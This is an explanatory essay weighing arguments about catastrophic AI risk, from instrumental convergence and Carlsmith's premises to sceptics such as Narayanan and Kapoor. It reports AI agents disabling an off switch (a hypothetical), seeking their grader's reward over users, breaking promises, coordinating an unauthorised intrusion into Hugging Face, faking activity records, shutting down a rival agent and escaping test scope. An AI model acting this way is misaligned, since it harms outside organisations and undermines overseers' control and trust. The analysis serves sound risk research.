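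An AI agent could resist being shut down without any fear of death. Suppose its only goal is to finish a long calculation, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will shut it down first. If disabling the off switch would cut that chance to 1 per cent, the agent would disable it, because its chance of finishing would rise from 95 to 99 per cent. It would leave the switch alone if it also had a strong enough goal of obeying its developers, but they would first have to succeed in giving it that goal.

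The agent in this example can plan, knows about the switch and has a way to disable it. A chess program never tries to get more computers, because its only options are chess moves. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises a deeper objection in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Gallow finds that a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to protect those desires and keep its options open, but finds no general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the theory gives Bostrom's fears weak support at best. However, AI companies train agents to finish long and difficult tasks, for which passwords, money and computing power are often useful, so the convergence may be stronger in commercial agents than in agents with randomly chosen desires.

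### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out this worry as an explicit argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He puts less weight than some earlier writers on AI rapidly improving itself or on a single system coming to dominate the world, and he tries not to assume that AI systems maximise a mathematical measure of value.

The argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from having power over people. Slightly simplified, the premises are:

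1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, on the order of a trillion dollars in total.
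5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true. Anyone who firmly rejects any premise can reject this argument for the conclusion.

The premises about feasibility and incentives look much less speculative than they did in 2022, since companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and compete hard to improve them. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many specialised services could provide most of the benefits of advanced AI, and that none of them would need broad aims of its own. That is still an option, but the leading companies have mostly chosen to build general-purpose agents.

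The main dispute is about whether safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look safe. Carlsmith gives several reasons to think they are. Developers can only reward behaviour they can measure, which is a stand-in for what they want. A system that behaves well in training may have learned a different objective that happened to produce the same behaviour. If it understands its situation, it may behave well only while people are checking. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) says the danger requires this kind of awareness, meaning the AI would have to know that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use.

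Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope disagree in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They point out that developers can read and change every number inside an AI system and test it in any situation they can simulate, which nobody can do to another person. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu blames the way companies train their models. He sees no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better, and he recommends narrower systems with more carefully chosen measures of success. Carlsmith could accept much of this, and the disagreement is over whether companies know how to train models "better".

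Whether AI systems could overpower humanity is a separate question, and it depends on how well people could resist. The final premise is the least controversial, although the computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that people shouldn't fear being succeeded by AI.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the most extreme position. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at almost every mental task) will kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like today's methods.

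Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that engineers don't write a modern AI system's goals. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves as they want in training, and nobody fully understands what those numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting preferences to be connected to the training only in complicated and unpredictable ways. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who had more surviving children but produced a species that invented contraception. Evolution also gave us a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, and we now make sweeteners that contain almost no energy.

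Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might have goals that seem bizarre to us, and that keeping billions of humans alive and well would almost certainly not be the most efficient way to achieve them. Even without hating us, it might use up what we need to live, or kill us to prevent us from building a rival. They also think developers would get only one try. A method of control that works on a system too weak to overthrow us might fail on the first system strong enough to do it, and then nobody could correct the mistake. They therefore want governments to agree to stop all development of superintelligence.

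Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger claim than Carlsmith's third premise. Carlsmith says that building safe systems may be hard enough for some developers to fail, while they say that with present methods everyone would fail. The comparison with evolution supports only part of this. Evolution couldn't quickly adjust human desires after contraception was invented, whereas developers can find an unwanted behaviour and retrain the model within weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that this works only on systems that can't hide the behaviour or resist the retraining. So it matters a great deal whether developers can correct the flaws in today's models.

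### How training can teach a model to want the score

Much of the training for today's agents uses reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. Developers hope the model will learn to do the task, but whenever the grader is right, a model that does the task because the user wants it done behaves the same as one that does it to get a high score. Training therefore cannot select for the first kind of model in those cases.

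When the grader can be fooled, training can favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose a model cheats in 10 per cent of its attempts at a programming task. The cheating attempts pass 80 per cent of the time and the honest ones 40 per cent. If each round of training reinforces attempts in proportion to how often they pass, the share of cheating after one round is

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 18%

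Nobody wants the model to cheat, but its odds of cheating double with every round, and after five rounds it cheats in 78 per cent of its attempts.

This is an example of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread by natural selection. In its simplest form it is

Change in a trait's frequency = covariance of the trait with success ÷ average success

The covariance measures how much the trait and success vary together. Here it is 0.036, and dividing it by the average success of 0.44 gives the same rise of about 8 percentage points in the first round.

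Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't cause success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to a small artificial learner and to small language models. The artificial learner was rewarded for the quality of its actions, and the researchers gave some actions a trait that merely tended to accompany quality. That trait became more common, and traits that tended to accompany poor actions became rarer. A model could therefore pick up a bad habit that never increased its reward, as long as the habit was more common in its successful attempts.

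Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, presents a more general framework. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from the safety organisations Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and from OpenAI and Anthropic, developed a method called Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks down the change in a trait into the training pressures behind it, so that developers can look for the cause of a misaligned trait and remove it. They tested the method on several kinds of training.

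The framework predicts that, for the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task. If a model trains on a thousand kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them seldom helps, but working out what the grader will reward can help on all of them. More varied training may therefore reduce narrow kinds of cheating while still encouraging the model to seek reward in general.

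### Models that side with their grader

Testing whether a model tries to please its grader requires tasks where the grader and the user disagree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such disagreements in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy might learn that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code while users preferred double ones, and another would learn the reverse. If both copies used the style the grader supposedly preferred, the model was putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

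They repeated this for three features of coding style and for every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which required 36 copies of each version. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earliest one did. The model's behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it wasn't simply becoming more responsive to authority in general.

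Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, and then faced a task that it could complete only by using it. This is how often it broke its promise:

| | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
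| Late version | 87% | 9% |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts. According to the documents in both cases, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points in the early version and 78 in the late one. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to regulators, the late version was again much more sensitive to the grader than the early one.

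The late version kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it expected honesty to score well, so it wasn't simply less honest. That makes the result more troubling in one way, because a company that rewarded honesty in its tests would see the model behave honestly and wouldn't know what it would do when nobody was grading its honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two open models that Redwood Research had trained until they cheated on programming tests. On one measure of coding style, cheating raised the shift in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

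The main result comes from one training run of one family of models, on mostly short programming tasks, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt, made during a training course, to repeat the study on the open model Olmo 3. The attempt found no such effect, but it's hard to know how much weight to give that, because Olmo's training may not have produced the trait, or the invented documents may not have changed the model's beliefs enough. Either way, we can't assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

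Wanting a high score is also very different from wanting to rule the world. A model that cared only about its score on the current task might do nothing more once it had the score. But it could still have a reason to interfere with the grading, and therefore to gain access to the computers that do the grading or hide what it was doing, as instrumental convergence would predict. OpenAI's agents did some of these things in July 2026.

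### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises to solve alone, using the method specified for each one. The specified method couldn't work for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises. Some of the agents stuck on these exercises looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a system they all used, and began leaving each other messages.

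In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed what happened next. On 8 July one agent started what became the main message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent assigned tasks to hundreds of others. On 11 July about 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose hacking safeguards OpenAI had turned off for the test.

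The agents were mostly trying to find out how OpenAI would score them. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 as looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. Many agents could have had the answers already, because the group had worked out how to generate them within hours. They held back because they thought the scoring program would check their records and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. The attack therefore resulted largely from a mistaken belief about the scoring program.

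By 12 July the agents had spread through much of Hugging Face's infrastructure and reached private databases and code repositories. Early that morning a large share of them stopped running simultaneously, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The intrusion was serious, but the harm was tiny compared with the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

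Some of the agents' behaviour fits instrumental convergence surprisingly well. In the sample of 100, 66 were interested in getting passwords or shared computing resources that might be useful later. Survival mattered less to them, and several agents took part in experiments likely to end their own runs or ruin their own scores, because the results would help the others. Bostrom's theory allows for this because it treats survival as a means to other goals, but the agents' behaviour shows that we shouldn't expect every AI system to defend its own existence.

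The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries, all of them small tests, in about 7 per cent of the records they examined. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. These concerns rarely stopped them, though one agent refused to take part and another persuaded the group not to email a real researcher under false pretences. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

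The investigation had important limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the records were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of them. They saw no specific sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

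In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in their instructions, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. The July attack is at least a small example, because the agents gained access that nobody had authorised and kept looking for more.

### A lapse in safeguards or a warning

One reading of the attack is that OpenAI was careless, as California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues in his lawsuit against the company. A lot of evidence supports this reading. OpenAI gave agents impossible exercises, turned off safeguards and connected supposedly isolated agents to a shared system. Agents had used an earlier version of that system to leave each other messages in June, and had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI replaced the system and restarted the experiments on 7 July, and the agents set up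 a new message board the next day. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that some training had taught agents to collaborate, which may explain why they accepted each other's instructions so readily.

Anthropic's own incidents might seem to support this reading. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions when Claude models entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and testing, and found no other cases as serious. In a letter to Congress, the company said the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. It later backed away from this claim, according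 to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

A model has some excuse for attacking a target it thinks is imaginary, but the OpenAI agents had recognised Hugging Face as a real company outside their task. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute produced another case, which is harder to dismiss as a one-off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, which the institute had deliberately given internet access, went beyond the intended scope of an exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), in ways that affected real people and organisations. That rate is far higher than four incidents in 481 million records, but most of those records came from settings where the model had little opportunity to do anything similar, so the rate among models that do have the opportunity is more informative.

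Others read the attack as a warning of worse to come. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, and thought it might be the last we get. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a widely used method of training AI from human feedback, makes the most detailed comparison between the attack and an AI takeover, in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He argues that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. Agents found each other, organised, gained more access and ended up controlling the computers that ran their test. The main things missing were an ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles.

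Those are very large omissions. An agent that breaks into a company to improve its score might stop once it has the score, while one that seeks lasting power wouldn't. But nobody gave these agents the goal of attacking anyone, and they still carried out a coordinated attack that lasted for days just to pass a test. More capable agents with equally trivial aims could do much more damage.

The two readings are partly compatible. Better isolation would probably have prevented the attack, as Bonta's case implies, but it wouldn't have changed what the agents tried to do. The disagreement is about whether ordinary improvements in training and security will keep working as agents become more capable. Christiano doubts this because models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

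### What Anthropic's risk report can establish

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. It argued that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

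ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026) reports that the company had rated the same risk "very low" in February and that behaviour in tests contributed to the higher rating. In one test, several agents competed in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

In October, METR reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public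 version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions. METR had much more access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

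A model that is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe gives little reason to trust its successor. If Anthropic's safety case had rested mainly on good evidence about the model's aims, some of that evidence might have applied to the next model. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are also becoming harder to oversee.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

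If the attack was mainly a lapse, agents should largely stop behaving this way when developers remove impossible exercises, fix the grading and train against cheating, and the improvement should last as models become more capable. If it was a warning, the behaviour should return in new forms, and more capable models should be better at hiding it.

Researchers could test this by giving agents a realistic chance to break into a simulated company that has no connection to a real one. They should vary what the agents stand to gain and how much harm the break-in would do. Agents that will break a rule to pass a test, but stop when continuing could cut off a hospital's power, are much less dangerous than agents that carry on. Researchers could also check what agents do after they receive their score. If the agents give up the access they gained, they probably wanted only the score. It would be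 much more worrying if they kept it and looked for more.

The number of trials matters because rare behaviour can have large effects. If none of 300 agents attacked anyone, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, which would mean 200 attackers among 20,000 agents. In July, one agent's message board drew in about 1,200 others, so researchers also need to test agents in large groups.

Investigators should also look for the causes in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. They could compare saved versions of the July model, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, to see when its agents became willing to attack outsiders. If this began after training on a few badly graded tasks, removing those tasks might be enough. The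 willingness would be much harder to remove if it grew steadily across many kinds of training, as reward-seeking might under Van der Weij and colleagues' framework.

A test that finds no problem would still leave some doubt, because models can recognise tests. In one example, Højmark and colleagues told GPT-5.5 directly that its grader would reward something different from what its user wanted, and the model treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user. Developers therefore also need to check what agents do in ordinary work, where the agents have less reason to treat the situation as a test.

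## The view that AI is unlikely to cause harm on this scale

Some researchers accept that AI is becoming very capable and that agents sometimes misbehave, but still don't expect a global catastrophe. They make three claims that are easy to confuse: that AI won't be capable enough, that it won't get enough power over the world, and that institutions will respond in time. Evidence against one claim doesn't necessarily weaken the other two.

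### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades and with people in control. "We're not AI skeptics", Narayanan says in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*.

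Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that a new AI method has little effect until companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations change how they work. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives the example of language models. Companies built them into code editors, and individuals now use those editors to make simple apps. Each step can happen only so fast. Electricity took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam engine.

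Narayanan and Kapoor also think the word "intelligence" confuses the debate. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they divide intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is how much it can change the world around it. A chess program is extremely capable but has no power beyond the board. They think people can limit AI's power through restricted permissions, monitoring and human approval, even as they let it become more capable.

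The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario about AI automating its own development, disputes most of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of the essay's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that control without alignment is enough.

### Whether AI will be capable enough

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities advance rapidly. By November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected capabilities to keep improving quickly.

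Others doubt that today's methods will go far enough. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* (2026) that human scientists form new hunches as they work, while a language model does most of its learning in training, after which its weights are fixed. He says it can read the results of an experiment but has no reliable way to build up the implicit knowledge of an experienced researcher. That may be a weakness, but it has mattered less than one might have expected, as AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

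The general claim that AI can't do long or economically valuable work has become much weaker. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, a 27-hour horizon would grow tenfold in a year, to nearly seven working weeks.

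The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The 2025 score is therefore no longer good evidence that agents are nowhere near doing real jobs, though the best model still falls short on most of the projects.

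Sceptics have better evidence on open-ended work. METR's longest time horizons come from tasks with checkable answers, which much research lacks. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor's team gave agents six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, then asked the papers' original authors to review the results.

R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that papers by two AI agents were both rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they abandoned promising ideas after poor tests and persisted with bad ones. When their own AI reviewers pointed out problems, they mostly added caveats. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget.

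Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The agents mainly ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have overtaken. But in October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found something similar. It tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they hadn't seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 per cent of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments.

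OpenAI's own figures are also mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents finish 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks about running models efficiently.

These results matter because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor thought researchers were nowhere close to this. They also thought it wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI system. But they admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. They now say they take it seriously and plan to measure progress towards it regularly. The view that agents can't do open-ended research in 2026 still has support, but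 it gives little reassurance about what they will be able to do in 2028.

### Whether AI will get enough power

Organisations that adopt AI slowly also give it power slowly. Early in 2026 the evidence for slow adoption was fairly good. *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, in The Indian Express, reported that 38 per cent of employees told Gallup their workplace had integrated AI, almost unchanged from the previous quarter. It also cited another survey in which 80 per cent of firms saw no effect on productivity or employment. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the spread of AI "surprisingly slow".

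Use has since grown, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September. But using a chatbot once a week is very different from relying on it to run a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor note in the guide that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, less than 1 per cent of its users used them on a given day. In software, where adoption has gone furthest, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, which is the kind of bottleneck the normal-technology view predicts.

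However, average adoption is a poor measure of catastrophic risk. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. If a few AI companies hand their research and security to agents, slow adoption in other industries won't reduce the risk much. A slow start may also be weak evidence about what comes later. *ai is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't show AI is continuous with past technologies.

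Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption to cause harm. Their argument that adoption is slow therefore responds to predictions of sudden mass unemployment and, to some extent, to fears that societies will soon hand control to AI, but it doesn't address the fear that a terrorist will use a model next month.

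Their main reply on misaligned systems is that companies won't trust an AI system with anything important until it has proved itself on less important work, so a system that took its instructions far too literally would fail long before anyone let it run a factory. They wrote in 2025 that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

The July attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this argument, because the agents gained access to the company's systems without anyone giving it to them. Better isolation would probably have stopped them, so the attack doesn't refute the claim that people can control misaligned agents. But controlling them doesn't look easy, since OpenAI had strong reasons to contain its agents and still failed.

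METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report points to the same conclusion, since it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities. If control were already the main reason the risk is low, the reviewers should have been able to give the safeguards more credit.

A related argument is that humanity would have to pass several checkpoints before a superintelligence could destroy it, and could stop at any of them. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people can simply choose not to build a dangerous machine. Others note that an AI would need people to supply its electricity and chips, or that people could switch it off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues set out this argument formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) and find it unconvincing. They argue that a superintelligence could get past the later checkpoints by hacking, persuading people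 and copying itself, and that people may not recognise the early ones or agree to stop. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, but no leading company paused.

The reply about the later checkpoints assumes a system that can do almost anything a planner might want, an idea Narayanan and Kapoor consider incoherent. They predict, for example, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. People who disagree about how capable AI can become will also disagree about whether an off switch would work, so the checkpoints argument can't settle much on its own. The argument is stronger when applied to near-term systems, which still depend on data centres that people own and guard.

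### Whether institutions will respond in time

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely mainly on making society more resilient. Their favourite example is computer security. Automated tools have for years been better at finding software flaws than unaided people, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them too, and had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. Software became safer, although for a time 15-year-olds could bring down some of the world's largest websites.

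They contrast this with trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make and fairly easy to monitor, but AI has no similar bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Restricting a model can give defenders time, but to keep restrictions in place permanently, governments would need more and more control over what people may publish and research.

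This is a good argument for building defences, but it doesn't show that anyone will build them. Kapoor and Narayanan call American policy on resilience underwhelming so far, and blame a government that struggles with ordinary lawmaking. They want better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and security help for schools, hospitals and power grids. They expect poorly defended systems like these to be at real risk, and warn that AI could again upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

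The comparison with past technologies is also incomplete, because societies adapted to electricity, cars and the internet by learning from mistakes they could survive. Defenders can learn from a computer worm that does billions of dollars in damage, but learning the same lesson from an engineered pandemic might mean millions of deaths. Some sceptics argue that physical limits would stop any such disaster from spreading that far.

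Another sceptical argument is that AI is dangerous only in combination with ordinary human failings, such as carelessness, greed and believing the hype, so we should work on those failings rather than on takeover scenarios. The July attack gives this some support, since OpenAI's mistakes were clearly part of the cause. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that the argument becomes trivial if every bad outcome counts as a human failing. We would also need to study the worst scenarios to learn which failings matter. To prevent another careless test, for example, we have to know what agents do during one.

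The claim about institutions has the least supporting evidence of the three. It is partly a recommendation, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge.

### How people arrive at large estimates

In a series of blog posts called *Exaggerating the Risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that prominent estimates of risk, including some of Toby Ord's, are much higher than the published evidence supports. He thinks people who announce a large probability should give readers a detailed argument for it, and that the crucial step in these arguments often has the least support.

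Thorstad criticizes Carlsmith's report, among other work. An agent may find some extra power useful, but that doesn't show it would seek enough to disempower humanity, which needs separate evidence. Many of OpenAI's agents took an interest in passwords they might need later, which is evidence that agents find some extra power useful, but not much evidence that they would seek power on that scale.

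Long arguments also leave a lot of room for judgement. If someone gives each of six premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has a 26 per cent chance. At 60 per cent each it's about 5 per cent, and at 40 per cent it's 0.4 per cent. Reasonable people could defend 80, 60 or 40 per cent for most of the premises. Narayanan and Kapoor say in an essay listed in their *At a glance* that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy.

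In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad also questions the idea that self-improving AI would race far ahead of us, partly because good ideas get harder to find. A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose AI's research ability first doubles in a year, and each doubling lets AI do research twice as fast. If each new doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, it needs only 0.75 times as long, and an endless series of doublings would fit into four years:

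1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4

If each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down. So AI could do all AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. Thorstad gives computer chips as one example of diminishing returns. Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

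Recent evidence doesn't suggest that AI progress is slowing. In early 2025, METR estimated that AI's time horizon was doubling about every seven months, and the latest figure is roughly half that. But companies also spent far more on staff and computing power over the same period, so the faster pace may not mean that ideas have become easier to find.

Some people who take the risks seriously accept part of Thorstad's complaint. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* acknowledges that most warnings of extinction are comparatively vague and do not explain step by step how current systems would lead to it. This has improved a little since July, because investigators can now describe how one real group of agents organised an attack.

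Thorstad's criticism is a strong reason to distrust precise numbers, but a weaker reason to think the risk is low. If nobody has good grounds for an estimate of 10 per cent, the same is true of 0.1 per cent, and of the low figures that skilled forecasters have given.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

A different objection is that discussing catastrophe does damage even if the risk is real, because it distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. A *Nature* editorial in 2023, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Thorstad similarly argues that technology companies use the subject to look responsible while avoiding pressure over the harm they are doing now.

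Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that concern about catastrophic risks from AI distracts from its present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws about deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks, the opposite of what the distraction objection predicts. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. They aren't disinterested, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI.

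In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how such narratives affect public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some people read five headlines and opening texts about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks.

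This is how reading about existential threats changed the ratings, compared with the control group:

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

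The asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The only result that looks like distraction, the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third study. In that study, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

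The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss present harms, but they don't show what years of such coverage would do. A person can also rate both dangers highly without giving anything up, while a legislator with time for one bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose. The strongest form of the distraction claim is about those choices, and nobody has tested it with a similar experiment.

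Campaigners worry that warnings of extinction don't work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings haven't produced sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Even so, more than a third of people in a 2025 YouGov survey, reported by The Indian Express, were concerned that AI would end human life.

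### What would change people's minds

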